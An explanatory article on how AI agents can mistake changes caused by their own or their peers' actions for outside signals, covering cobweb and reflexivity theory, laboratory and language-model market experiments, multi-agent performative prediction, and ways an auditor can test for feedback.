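# When AI agents mistake other agents' actions for independent signals about the world

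## What the mistake is and when another agent's action is real evidence

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out with little human supervision. Companies use agents to order stock, set prices and write software, and private investors have begun to use them too. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, notes that the American broker Robinhood announced in May 2026 that customers could connect their own agents to their accounts to automate trading. Agents learn about the world through signals such as a price, an order book, a usage log or a folder of shared files. Often several agents read the same signal and change it by responding to it. An agent may then treat a change as news from outside when it or other agents caused it, and change the signal again by acting on it.

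### Signals from outside and signals from within

A signal is exogenous if the agents' actions do not affect it, as with rainfall for a group of wheat traders. It is endogenous if their actions partly or wholly produce it, as the traders' orders help produce the price of wheat. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) compares the two cases to roulette and poker. Bets do not affect where a roulette ball lands, so a gambler can estimate the odds from past spins. In poker the outcome depends on the other players, so a record of past hands partly reflects how they behaved.

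A causal diagram shows the difference. It has three boxes, for the world, the agents' actions and the signal. Arrows run from the world and the actions to the signal, and another runs from the signal back to the actions because the agents look at the signal before they act. A naive agent treats the latest signal as exogenous, which in effect leaves out the arrow from actions to signal.

*Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026) contains a formal model of this agent. The agent receives a signal *y* generated by its neighbours' weighted actions, but it does not see the individual actions. It explains the signal with a simpler model, *y* = *θz* + noise, where *z* is some feature of the surroundings and *θ* is a number to learn from data. In the simplest case, *z* is always 1, and the agent assumes a static background whose level is *θ*. More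 data will sharpen its estimate of that level but will never show it that the neighbours affect the signal, because the model has no term for them.

According to Danielsson and Shin, trouble arises only when individuals react to their environment and their actions also affect it. They illustrate this with the Millennium Bridge in London, which began to sway within moments of its opening on 10 June 2000. Walking exerts a small, alternating sideways force, and when thousands of people step independently, these forces should cancel out. But people on a moving deck all adjust their stance at the same moment to keep their balance. These adjustments pushed the bridge further, which made people adjust more. A gust of wind could start the motion, and the walkers kept it going after the gust had passed, though each of them might reasonably have thought the wind was still causing it.

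### Five purchasing agents

Suppose five purchasing agents want to know how much outside customers will buy. They don't see the customers' orders, but they all read an index of market activity that includes their own orders, which rise with their estimates. The index equals 10 plus 0.8 times the average of the agents' last estimates. The 10 is outside demand, which never changes. The 0.8 is the feedback strength, which is how far the observed signal moves when the agents' average estimate moves by one unit. Feedback is positive if a higher estimate raises the signal, as here, and negative if it lowers the signal.

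All five agents are naive. They start from an estimate of zero, and each adopts the latest reading as its new estimate.

| Round | Average last estimate | Index reading | Part due to outside demand | Part due to an agent's own estimate | Part due to its four peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 | 10 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 18 | 24.4 | 10 | 2.9 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 24.4 | 29.5 | 10 | 3.9 | 15.6 |
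| 10 | 43.3 | 44.6 | 10 | 6.9 | 27.7 |
| In the long run | 50 | 50 | 10 | 8 | 32 |

The readings rise towards 50, the only estimate that reproduces itself, since 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 50. Along the way, each reading seems to confirm the last. An agent that raised its estimate to 18 next reads 24.4 and concludes that demand is growing and that it had been too cautious. Its forecast errors also shrink, from 8 to 6.4 to 5.1, as they would if its estimate were approaching the true value. Once the agents reach 50, they expect 50 and read 50, so a check on their forecasting accuracy would find no error, even though their estimate of outside demand is five times too high.

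Whether that counts as an error depends on what the agents need to know. As a forecast of the index, 50 is exact. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) describes market risk in similar terms, as the fixed point between the risk that traders perceive and the risk that results, because traders who expect trouble act in ways that cause volatility. Someone who must sell tomorrow needs to know tomorrow's price, regardless of who moved it. A purchasing agent that fills a warehouse for customers who want 10 needs to know what those customers want, and it can't learn that from the index alone.

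### Own actions, peers' actions and shared sources

At the end of the example, an agent's own estimate accounts for 8 points of the reading and its peers' estimates account for 32. A peer is another agent acting in the same environment, whether or not the two communicate. An agent can in principle look up its own actions, but it has to learn or infer what its peers did.

People often fail to look up their own past actions, trivial as that sounds. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, describes a diner who orders another meal whenever a waiter passes because he is still hungry and his earlier orders have not arrived. Sterman found much the same behaviour in the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain in which four players, from retailer to factory, order stock from one another. On average, the 44 players whose records he analysed took account of only about a third of the beer they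 had ordered but not yet received. Customer demand in the game rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and then stayed there. When Sterman asked the players afterwards to sketch it, most drew demand rising to a peak of 12 to 40 cases and then falling. Only the retailers had seen customers' orders. The others had attributed to customers the swings that they and their fellow players had produced, and many said that better forecasts of customer demand would have helped them.

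Peers' actions are harder to spot, even for someone who studies the signal carefully. Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2003), in *Learning in Cobweb Experiments*, had groups of six people predict a price for 50 rounds. Their predictions, plus a small random shock, determined the price, but the experimenters deliberately put them in the naive agent's position by not telling them so. In the two treatments with strong feedback, prices fluctuated significantly more than they would have with correct expectations, and the fluctuations had no regular pattern that a forecaster could easily have exploited. The price record gave participants little reason to suspect that it reflected one another's predictions.

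The error can also arise where nobody moves a signal, when several reports rely on the same piece of evidence. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) imagines three analysts who predict that a firm will default. Their agreement is strong evidence if one has read the firm's accounts, another has seen its bank payments and the third has interviewed its suppliers. But if all three drew on the same credit-rating report, they have only one piece of evidence among them, even if their arguments are different and detailed. A system of AI agents can create this situation itself by sending one document to several agents and then pooling their answers.

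An agent may even lose track of a source within its own reasoning. *XYEval* (2026) tested agents on tasks to which the researchers had added a misleading suggestion from the user. In the agents' reasoning, first-person claims ("I think…") that adopted or assessed the suggestion more than doubled, as counted by a language model. Another agent that later read both the user's message and the first agent's conclusion could easily mistake them for two independent opinions.

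### Learning from peers without double counting

An agent that responded by ignoring its peers would make a different mistake. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) describes a simple case in which each agent repeatedly receives a private signal, acts, and then sees what the others did. No agent's payoff depends on the others' actions, and no action affects the private signals, so the only reason to watch a peer is that its action may reflect something the observer has not seen. In the causal diagram, this adds a path from the world to the peer's private information, then to its action, and then to the observer.

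An agent can therefore get real information from a signal that consists entirely of agents' actions. Galanis ran prediction markets in which three AI traders each received private clues to a yes-or-no question, and only the combined clues settled the answer. The price moved only when the traders bought or sold. Even so, in the two easiest of four clue structures, the median market gave the right answer a probability of almost 1. That figure fell to 0.73 in the third structure and to 0.5, no better than a coin toss, in the hardest, where the traders had to reason through more than two levels of what others know about what others know. Stronger models, which Galanis tested in April 2026, did better in the three easier structures. In the hardest they failed about as often, but their prices were near 0.5, whereas weaker models had been confidently wrong. These results measure how well a market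 pools its traders' clues. We cannot tell from them whether a wrong price arose because traders inferred too little from one another's trades or because they counted the same trade twice.

When all five purchasing agents are at 50, their estimates are copies of the index, so none of them can learn anything from the others. Suppose one agent then hears privately that a large customer plans to buy less, and it cuts its estimate to 30 and holds it there. The average estimate falls to 46 and the next index reading to 46.8. That drop of 3.2 is real evidence for the other four agents, because it reflects news they had not heard. They adopt 46.8 as their estimate, and the index falls again, to about 44.8. This second drop reflects only their own reaction to the first, so treating it as new evidence counts the same news twice. If they go on this way, the index ends near 41.1, a total fall of 8.9,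 of which the news accounted for 3.2.

Under Bara's definition, a further report *Z* adds nothing if *I*(Θ; *Z* | *R*) = 0, where Θ is the unknown state of the world and *R* is the set of reports an agent already has. In other words, someone who knows *R* learns nothing more about Θ from *Z*. An agent that knew the formula for the index and its peers' habits could have calculated the second drop from the first, so for that agent the second drop adds nothing. Reports with a common origin can still add information. For example, two agents that read the same long document may extract different facts from it, so the second reading is worth something, though usually less than a second document would be. The mistake is to count a peer's action as independent when it is not, or to count it again when it comes back.

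### Origins of the idea

Economists first studied the problem in farm prices. In 1930 Henry Schultz, Jan Tinbergen and Umberto Ricci, apparently independently, explained how prices and harvests can swing when farmers plan next year's output from this year's price. Ezekiel (1938) drew their work together in *The Cobweb Theorem*. His theory required that a producer expect present prices to last and assume "that his own production plans will not affect the market", according to Poitras (2023) in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*. One farmer's plans barely affect the market, but the plans of all farmers together do. At MIT, Jay Forrester applied the study of feedback to firms, calling it industrial dynamics, and ran simulations on a computer that could handle 1,500 variables, according to the MIT News Office (1961). The investor George Soros gave the idea its best-known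 name, reflexivity. In *Remarks delivered at the Institute for Human Sciences*, Soros (1995) distinguished a cognitive function, by which people's thinking reflects reality, from a participating function, by which their decisions affect it. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros (2014) accepted that this was common sense but complained that economists had ignored it. He overlooked Ezekiel, but his complaint has some merit against the later models Poitras describes, which replaced the naive forecaster with rational expectations.

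Knowing about reflexivity is at best a partial safeguard. In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) asked three language models to forecast whether the American stock market would rise or fall each month during two past booms and busts, with and without an explanation of reflexivity. When the models had 60 months of price history, the full explanation raised accuracy from 52.8% to 59.0% for GPT-5 and from 54.9% to 59.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, but lowered it from 56.2% to 52.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 36 months of history, GPT-5 got worse too. Each figure rests on 144 forecasts, so chance could account for differences of this size. The models were also forecasting prices from 1996 to 2009, which they could not affect, so the test does not show whether an agent would recognise its own influence.

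### Questions for an auditor

Agents can safely treat some endogenous signals as independent. Danielsson and Shin expect little or no feedback where a trader is small relative to the market, or where the active traders hold diverse positions. The minority game is a model in which many agents choose between two options and the less popular choice wins. The agents can act on the record of past winners or on random numbers, and *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* reports that in the standard game the origin of this information is to some extent irrelevant. An auditor has to find out whether a given signal can safely be treated as independent, and can begin with these questions.

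- Who can move it? The list should include the agent itself, its peers, and whoever supplies the reports or data behind the signal. The agent's own log of past and pending actions is the cheapest place to start.
- By how much? This is the feedback strength, and a small trial may understate it. When the engineers tested the Millennium Bridge after its closure, the movement grew only slightly until 156 people were walking on it, and then sharply with ten more.
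- With what delay? Beer Game players below the factory waited at least three weeks for an order to arrive, and longer when their supplier had run out. An agent that looked for the effect of its order after one week would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the signal was exogenous.
- Who else is reading it? One purchasing agent's estimate contributes only 0.16 to the feedback strength of 0.8. If it alone followed the index while the other four kept their estimates at zero, the reading would settle at about 11.9 instead of 50.

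## Calculating whether the error fades or grows

When the five purchasing agents adopted each new index reading, the gap between their estimate and its resting point of 50 shrank from 50 to 40 and then to 32. Each round multiplied the gap by 0.8, the feedback strength. In other systems where agents watch a signal that they move, we can likewise calculate how fast the gap will close or whether it will widen if we know the size and sign of the feedback and the rule the agents use to revise their estimates.

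A closing gap means only that the agents are approaching an estimate that produces a signal equal to itself. If the signal equals an outside level *A* plus *α* times the average estimate, the agents settle at *A*/(1 − *α*). For the purchasing agents, this is 10/0.2, or 50. If their orders lowered the index instead, with a feedback strength of −0.8, they would settle at 10/1.8, or about 5.6, and underestimate outside demand by almost half.

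### The cobweb model

Economists worked out the arithmetic for producers who must decide how much to grow before they know the price. Suppose that buyers want *a* − *dp* units at a price *p*, and that producers whose average forecast is *f* bring *sf* units to market. The price settles where the two quantities are equal:

*a* − *dp* = *sf*, so *p* = *a*/*d* − (*s*/*d*)*f*

The feedback is negative because a higher forecast leads to a larger harvest, which lowers the price. Its size, *b* = *s*/*d*, is large when producers respond strongly to the expected price and buyers respond weakly to the actual price.

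Bao, Duffy and Hommes (2011), in *Learning, Forecasting and Optimizing*, derive supply from profits. Each of their six firms pays 3*q*² to produce *q* units. A firm that forecasts a price *f* maximizes its expected profit by producing *f*/6, so the six firms together supply a quantity equal to their average forecast, and *s* is 1. Demand is 63 − 1.05*p*, so *b* is 1/1.05, or 20/21.

At the resting price *p*\*, the forecast equals the price. The equation above gives *p* − *p*\* = −*b*(*f* − *p*\*). Naive producers use the last price as their next forecast, so each round multiplies the gap between the price and *p*\* by −*b*. The minus sign makes the price jump from one side of *p*\* to the other. The jumps shrink if *b* is below 1, grow if it is above 1, and stay the same size if it is exactly 1.

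A widely used laboratory version sets the price at (20/21)(123 − average forecast), plus a little noise, and has a resting price of 60. If everyone starts with a forecast of 50, producers supply too little and the price is 69.5. Naive producers then forecast 69.5 for the next round and supply too much, so the price drops to 50.9. The next two prices are 68.6 and 51.8. Because 20/21 is just below 1, the gap between the price and 60 takes about 14 rounds to halve, and the price first comes within one unit of 60 in round 48.

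### Moving part of the way

Under adaptive expectations, an agent moves its old forecast only part of the way towards the latest observation:

new forecast = old forecast + *w* × (latest price − old forecast)

A weight *w* of 1 gives the naive rule. If the old forecast is *x* away from the resting point, the price it produces is −*bx* away. The new forecast is therefore (1 − *w*)*x* − *wbx* away, so each round multiplies the gap by 1 − *w*(1 + *b*). The gap shrinks if this multiplier is between −1 and 1, which requires *w* to be below 2/(1 + *b*).

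With *b* = 1.5, naive agents diverge because their gap grows by 50% each round. If the same agents move halfway, the multiplier is 1 − 0.5 × 2.5 = −0.25, and they converge within a few rounds. The table shows six cases, all starting from a forecast 10 units too low.

| Feedback strength | Weight *w* | Multiplier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
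| −20/21 | 1 (naive) | −0.95 | −10 | 9.5 | −9.1 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| −20/21 | 0.5 | 0.02 | −10 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| −1.5 | 1 (naive) | −1.5 | −10 | 15 | −22.5 | 33.8 | 384 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −10 | 2.5 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.8 | 1 (naive) | 0.8 | −10 | −8 | −6.4 | −5.1 | −1.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −10 | −9 | −8.1 | −7.3 | −3.9 |

Damping helps under negative feedback because the old forecast and the new price lie on opposite sides of the resting point, so a value between them is usually closer to it than either. Under positive feedback they lie on the same side. If the feedback strength *b* is below 1, the new price is closer, and an agent that moves only halfway towards it gives up half the improvement. With weight *w* on the new price, the error is multiplied by 1 − *w*(1 − *b*), which rises towards 1 as *w* falls. If *b* is above 1, this multiplier is above 1 for every positive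 weight, so damping slows the error's growth but doesn't stop it. Anyone adding damping to a system therefore needs to know the sign of the feedback first.

### Forecasting with the true model

Naive producers repeatedly forecast a high price when a low one is coming, and anybody who noticed the pattern could profit from it. *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (Muth, 1961) proposed that agents instead forecast what the true model of the market predicts. In the laboratory market, such an agent finds the forecast that would come true if everyone made it by solving *f* = (20/21)(123 − *f*), so it forecasts 60 from the first round. Whether the market is stable under naive forecasts no longer matters, because nobody is reacting to the last price.

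The true model includes the other agents. Suppose five of the six always forecast 50. The sixth would then be wrong to forecast 60. Its own forecast makes up a sixth of the average, and the only value that would come true is about 66.8. So the agent needs to know the price rule, and it also needs either to know how its peers forecast or to have good reason to think that they are all solving the same equation.

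Later researchers asked whether agents without this knowledge can learn it from data. One simple method is to use the average of all past prices as the forecast. This is equivalent to adaptive expectations with a weight of 1/*n* after *n* observations. However large *b* is, the weight eventually falls below 2/(1 + *b*), so under negative feedback the forecasts converge. In simulations by Hommes and colleagues with *b* = 7.75, agents using this method settled down after about ten rounds. In other models, agents fit a regression to past data and update it every round. In the linear cobweb model, both methods converge if the signed feedback strength is below 1, a condition economists call expectational stability.

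Negative feedback always meets that condition. Positive feedback meets it only when it is below 1, and even then learning can be extremely slow. If the purchasing agents averaged all their past readings, their estimate would be about 23 after 10 readings and about 39 after 1,000, still well short of 50.

These convergence results also assume that agents fit a model of the right form. *Least Squares Learning?* (Bao, Dai and Duffy, 2024) gave participants that form and let them choose its two numbers over 50 rounds. The price was 9 − 0.5 × forecast + 0.9 × weather, plus noise, so it settles at 6 + 0.6 × weather once forecasts are right on average. Almost all participants (97.8%) met a loose criterion of convergence. Forecasts came within 5% of the correct value for 55.2% of participants when the weather varied widely, but for only 10% and 17.7% in two treatments where it varied less. Many participants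 kept a wrong pair of numbers because it gave roughly the right forecasts.

Even a participant who found the correct pair would have learned only the combined effect of the weather and the forecasts. The outside part of the price is 9 + 0.9 × weather, which is 1.5 times the 6 + 0.6 × weather that a perfect learner ends up with.

### Experiments with people

In their cobweb experiment, Hommes and colleagues ran 18 markets with 108 people and varied the feedback strength. An S-shaped supply curve kept prices within bounds. In the two less stable treatments, naive agents would eventually have made the price swing between two values forever. With correct forecasts, only the random shocks would have moved the price, and its variance would have been 0.25.

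| Feedback strength at the resting price | Naive agents | Price variance, all 50 rounds | Price variance, last 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.87 | settle | 0.31 to 0.41 | 0.29 to 0.32 |
| −1.96 | keep swinging | 0.46 to 0.80 | 0.26 to 0.60 |
| −7.75 | keep swinging | 1.56 to 4.23 | 0.66 to 3.32 |

The ranges cover the six groups in each treatment. Average prices were close to the resting price in every treatment, so people found the right level even when they could not keep prices there. The naive threshold of 1 also predicted in which treatments prices would settle, although people were not simply following the naive rule, which would have produced a regular zigzag.

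In the least stable market, people earned an average of 29,840 points for accurate forecasts, whereas agents that all used adaptive expectations with a weight of 0.2 would have earned 37,950. That weight works because, with *b* = 7.75, the stability condition requires a weight below 2/8.75, or about 0.23. If the agents had all used a weight of 0.3, the market would have kept swinging.

*Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) isolates the effect of the sign by comparing two markets that were otherwise alike. One set the price at (20/21)(123 − average forecast) and the other at (20/21)(average forecast + 3). Both have a resting price of 60, and naive agents would close the gap to that price at the same rate in each. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer,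 Hommes and colleagues, 2004), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, describes how 78 people behaved in six negative-feedback and seven positive-feedback markets.

Under negative feedback, prices usually settled near 60 within ten rounds, far sooner than they would have with naive forecasts. Under positive feedback, people agreed with one another sooner, but on the wrong price. Most members of every group were forecasting within 5% of the market price by round 4, compared with round 8 under negative feedback, yet the price drifted slowly above and below 60 or hovered above it. *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) gives the example of a market where the group converged on a price near 30 within two or three rounds. Participants in both kinds of market earned close to the maximum. Agreement among agents and high accuracy scores therefore did not show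 that a positive-feedback market had found its resting price.

Hommes explains the contrast with a model in which agents switch to whichever simple rule has recently forecast best. They come to favor adaptive expectations under negative feedback and trend-following rules under positive feedback. A short calculation makes this plausible. Suppose every agent forecasts the last price plus 0.67 times the last price change, the average strength of trend-following that researchers estimated for people in the positive-feedback markets. Under negative feedback of 20/21, the gap would soon be multiplying by about −1.9 every round, and agents would quickly abandon the rule because of its large errors. Under positive feedback of the same size, the rule is stable and forecasts well, and the swings grow only if agents add more than 1.05 times the last change.

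People also had more trouble when they had to act on their forecasts. In the six-firm market described earlier, Bao, Duffy and Hommes had 180 people forecast prices, choose output, or do both. Prices tended towards the resting point in every treatment. They converged fastest when people only forecast and a computer chose the output. Prices fluctuated most and converged most slowly when the same person did both. An agent tested only on forecasting may therefore look steadier than it will be when it also places orders.

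### Experiments with language-model agents

In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) repeated the two-sign experiment with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over 50 rounds. They queried the models in March and April 2024, so the results are now historical. The agents knew which kind of feedback their market had and always saw the full list of past prices. The researchers also let each agent reread its own earlier answers and reasoning, and varied how many it could see.

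When agents could reread three of their own earlier answers, GPT-4 reached the resting price in about 10 to 15 rounds under negative feedback. GPT-3.5 took about 25, and its swings sometimes widened before they narrowed. Fully naive agents would have needed far longer, so something in the agents' forecasts must have damped the swings, although the paper describes them as naive in this market. When GPT-4 agents could reread only one answer, they failed to converge under either kind of feedback. Nothing else in the market had changed, so how much of its own reasoning an agent retains can determine whether a system is stable.

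Under positive feedback, GPT-4 settled slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 swung widely and slowly. In one GPT-3.5 market, a long rise stopped without any outside news when an agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though its written reasoning still predicted a further increase. The researchers attributed this to the randomness setting they had used.

Newer models can do much better when they have enough information to calculate the resting point. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in an asset market with the same positive feedback strength of 20/21, though agents had to forecast further ahead. The agents knew that the asset paid 3 a period and that the interest rate was 5%, so they could calculate its value as 3/0.05 = 60. In markets of identical agents, GPT-5 Mini and two Gemini models forecast 60 or very close to it throughout, while five other models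 produced price bubbles.

The researchers then put one GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash agent among five trend-following Qwen3-14B agents. It first predicted a price of 60, saw that the actual price was different, and began following the trend too. That was the right response by Muth's standard, since its peers had changed the true model. But neither model predicted its peers well. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 535.5 points a round and GPT-5 Mini 320.1, out of a possible 1,300.

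Negative feedback seems to be easier for language models, as it is for people. In an experiment from *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), models chose how much to produce while competing with a program that always chose its best response to the previous round. Higher total output lowered the price. GPT-4 consistently reached the theoretical equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its output, but production took longer to settle than it did against a competitor that produced its equilibrium amount from the start.

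Past signals can mislead agents even when they are irrelevant to the answer. In *When Machines Meet Each Other*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 50 GPT-5 agents decide whether to join an activity at an announced price. Each agent placed a different private value on joining, from 0 to 49, and gained a further *β*, set at 0.25 or 0.75, for every other participant. If everybody expects one more participant, about *β* more agents join, so *β* is the feedback strength. The equilibrium number of participants depends on the current price and *β*, not on earlier rounds.

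Without any history, the agents' forecasts of participation typically missed the equilibrium by 6.7 participants under weak feedback and 14.0 under strong feedback. Where prices had moved steadily one way, a long record cut the error to between 2 and 3 under weak feedback and to about 5 under strong feedback. Where prices had jumped back and forth towards a middle value, agents that saw only the latest round did worse than agents that saw no history, with an error of 15.9 under weak feedback. Given a long record of such prices, the error was 6.5 under weak feedback and 13.9 under strong feedback, about the same as with no history.

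The thresholds in the cobweb model depend on an agent's rule staying fixed, but a language-model agent's rule can change with the length of its memory, the pattern of past prices and the behaviour of its peers. An auditor can still use the formulas, but has to test the agents in the configuration that will be deployed and measure how far they move towards a new reading.

### Adding copies of an agent

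In the laboratory markets, the number of participants was fixed and the price depended on their average forecast. In many real systems, each new agent brings its own money or orders, so the total feedback grows with the number of agents. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) analyses this case. Performative prediction is prediction that changes the outcome being predicted. In the paper's model, several agents predict the same outcome from the same data, and the outcome moves against their predictions, as in the cobweb market. Each agent has an influence *λ*, such as a hedge fund's capital, and the collective influence *L* is the sum of the *λ*s. After every round, each agent adjusts its model to reduce its error, and the size of the adjustment depends on a learning rate *η*.

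They prove that, for a given set of influences and under some technical conditions, the agents converge if their learning rates are small enough. They also prove that, if all agents share a fixed learning rate, the system is chaotic when their collective influence exceeds a level they call a carrying capacity. Chaotic here means that there are infinitely many starting points from which any two paths keep coming arbitrarily close together and then moving apart again. The second proof covers models with two input variables and agents that start out identical and therefore remain so, as copies do.

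Their simulated example shows how the capacity works. Near its resting point, their update rule multiplies a small gap by 1 − 4.2*η*(1 + *L*). This has the same form as the cobweb multiplier 1 − *w*(1 + *b*), with *L* in place of *b*. Suppose the learning rate is 0.05 and each agent has an influence of 1.

| Number of copies | Multiplier near the resting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | converges smoothly |
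| 8 | −0.89 | converges with swings |
| 9 | −1.10 | no longer settles |
| 14 | −2.15 | chaotic in the simulation |

A developer who tested one copy would see it converge smoothly and have no warning of what nine would do, because the individual agent is the same whether there are eight copies or nine. Cutting the learning rate to 0.01 raises the limit to 46 copies. A lower rate allows more agents, but never an unlimited number. An operator can also stay under the limit by having new copies share the existing budget, because *L* depends on total influence, not on the number of agents.

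Copies also undermine the common assumption that individual mistakes in a crowd cancel out. Muth relied on this assumption but, as Hommes points out, only for cases where forecasting errors are not strongly correlated. If six agents make independent errors, the variance of their average error is a sixth of one agent's, but averaging does not reduce an error they all share. Even among people who could not see one another's forecasts, errors shared by the whole group made up more than 60% of the total squared error on average in both of Heemeijer and colleagues' treatments. Saxena and colleagues put the shared part at 41% in a market of six different language models. Using different models may reduce the correlation, but it does not make the agents independent.

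Positive feedback sets a stricter limit on the number of agents, because agents cannot raise it by adjusting their estimates more cautiously. Each purchasing agent adds 0.16 to the feedback strength of the index. If a sixth identical agent joins and brings its own orders, the strength rises from 0.8 to 0.96 and the resting point rises from 50 to 250, even though outside demand is still 10. A seventh agent raises the strength to 1.12, and the estimates then grow without limit. If agents move only a tenth of the way towards each reading, this growth is slower but still unlimited.

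## Testing whether a signal comes from outside or from the agents

We need the feedback strength to calculate whether an error will fade or grow. In the purchasing example, we knew it was 0.8 because we chose the rule for the index. An auditor of a real system usually has only a log of readings, and perhaps a log of orders, and has to use these or run an experiment to find out how much the agents move the signal they read.

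### What passive data cannot show

Suppose the auditor arrives after the five purchasing agents have settled, when they all expect 50 and the index reads 50. Outside demand of 10 with a feedback strength of 0.8 would produce this reading, as would outside demand of 30 with a strength of 0.4, or outside demand of 50 with no feedback.

Comparing several groups of agents doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a company runs a separate group in each region, and the groups in busier regions order more. Each agent's order may depend on local demand *x* and on the average order of its group:

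order = *c* × *x* + *β* × average order

The group's average order is *cx*/(1 − *β*). This equals 2*x* if *c* is 1 and *β* is 0.5, and also if *c* is 2 and the agents ignore one another. Both explanations fit every region equally well, however many regions the company adds.

Economists call this the reflection problem, after a 1993 paper by Charles Manski. According to *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016), Manski distinguished three reasons why members of a group behave alike. They may respond to one another's behaviour, respond to one another's characteristics, or have something in common. Only the first is feedback, and Manski concluded that separating the three requires very strong assumptions, even in a linear model. Many AI agents run on the same model with much the same instructions, so similar behaviour is weak evidence that they influence one another.

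Time stamps remove part of the problem. *Friends, Key Players and the Adoption and Use of Experience Goods* (2024) points out that a later purchase cannot cause an earlier one, so only behaviour in the same period remains ambiguous in this way. But outside conditions persist over time, which can look like feedback. Suppose outside demand now fluctuates, and each round it keeps a fraction *ρ* of its last departure from its average and adds a random shock. The agents copy the last reading, so an auditor who regresses the index on their estimates is regressing it on its own past. With feedback strength *α*, the slope in a long record will be (*α* + *ρ*)/(1 + *αρ*).

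| True feedback strength *α* | Persistence of outside demand *ρ* | Feedback strength the auditor would infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A more careful analysis could identify the middle case, in which the last two readings both help predict the next one. But it could not distinguish the first case from the last without outside information about demand, because swapping *α* and *ρ* does not change the index's statistical behaviour.

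Engineers face a related bias when they estimate how a system responds from data gathered while a controller is running. Suppose an agent manages a reserve of grain and tries to hold the price at a target. Each unit it releases lowers the price by 1, and within the same recorded hour it releases 2 units for every 1 that the price is above the target. If an outside shock would have raised the price by 3, the agent releases 2 units and the price ends up 1 above the target. A shock of 6 leads to a release of 4 units and a price 2 above the target. A regression of price on units released would suggest that each unit raises the price by 0.5. That slope is just the reciprocal of the agent's own rule and contains no information about how the market responds.

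The agent can remove this bias by adding a random amount to each release and recording it. Suppose it adds 3 units. The price starts to fall, and the agent, following its usual rule, cuts the release by 2. The release ends up 1 unit higher and the price 1 lower than without the addition. Averaged over many such additions, the ratio of the two changes is −1, the true effect. This works because the random amounts are unrelated to the outside shocks.

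*Who Matters to Whom?* (2026) calls the general requirement excluded variation, which here means something that changes the peers' behaviour and can affect the outcome only through that behaviour. Gaps in a network sometimes provide this variation. If agent A watches B, and B watches C, but A never sees C, then news that only C receives can reach A only through B. *A Structural Model for Detecting Communities in Networks* (2022) uses such indirect connections to separate the influence of peers from that of their circumstances. Agents that all read the same index have no such gaps, so someone has to create the variation deliberately.

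### Pulsing one's own actions

In a perturbation test, an agent makes a small, known change to its own action to see whether the signal or its peers respond. Goyal, Narayan and colleagues (2018), in *Elasticity Detection*, built one for internet traffic as part of a system called Nimbus. A sender shares a link with other traffic that it cannot observe directly. Some of that traffic may be elastic, speeding up when capacity is free and slowing down when it is not, as a large download does. Other traffic is inelastic, such as a constant-rate stream. The sender can keep delays short against inelastic traffic by slowing down whenever a queue builds up, but if the traffic is elastic, the other senders would take whatever capacity it gave up.

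Passive measurement did not distinguish elastic from inelastic traffic here either. When the researchers ran a sender against each kind, it got about half the link both times, and its own contribution to the queue looked nearly the same. Their detector works in four steps.

1. The sender pulses its rate five times a second. For the first quarter of each cycle it sends faster, by up to a quarter of the link's capacity. For the rest of the cycle it sends slower, by up to a twelfth of capacity, so its average rate stays the same.
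2. It estimates the competing traffic. While the link is busy, the sender's share of the traffic coming out equals its share of the traffic going in. If it sends at a rate *S*, the receiver gets *R* and the link's capacity is *μ*, then the competing traffic is *μS*/*R* − *S*. On a link of 96 megabits a second, a sender that transmits 40 and gets 32 through can infer that 120 are arriving in total, 80 of them from others.
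3. It looks for its own pulse in that estimate. A Fourier transform of the last five seconds shows how strongly the competing traffic varies at each frequency. The sender divides the strength at 5 cycles a second by the greatest strength found between 5 and 10.
4. If the ratio is at least 2, it treats the competing traffic as elastic.

Elastic traffic varies in response to the pulse because most internet senders transmit a new packet when they receive an acknowledgement of an earlier one. A burst from the Nimbus sender delays their packets, which delays the acknowledgements and then the next packets. The researchers first tried to correlate the Nimbus sender's rate with the competing traffic, but this required knowing how long the other senders took to react. Looking for the pulse's frequency in the competing traffic avoids this problem, because a delayed reaction to a pulse that repeats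 5 times a second still repeats 5 times a second.

On an emulated link, the detector was right more than 98% of the time when the competing traffic was all elastic or all inelastic, and about 85% of the time when it was an equal mix. The ratio was typically about 1 for inelastic traffic and 10 for elastic traffic. With the threshold set at 2, which is a compromise, the system detected elastic traffic about three times in four when it made up a quarter of the total.

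The detector missed traffic that reacts slowly. One protocol, PCC-Vivace, adjusts its rate over periods longer than a fifth of a second, so the detector classified it as inelastic. The researchers could detect PCC-Vivace's response when they slowed the pulse to 2 cycles a second. A negative result therefore rules out only a response at the speed tested. The detector also gave false alarms on links with very little room for a queue, where lost packets distorted the estimate of competing traffic and made all traffic look elastic.

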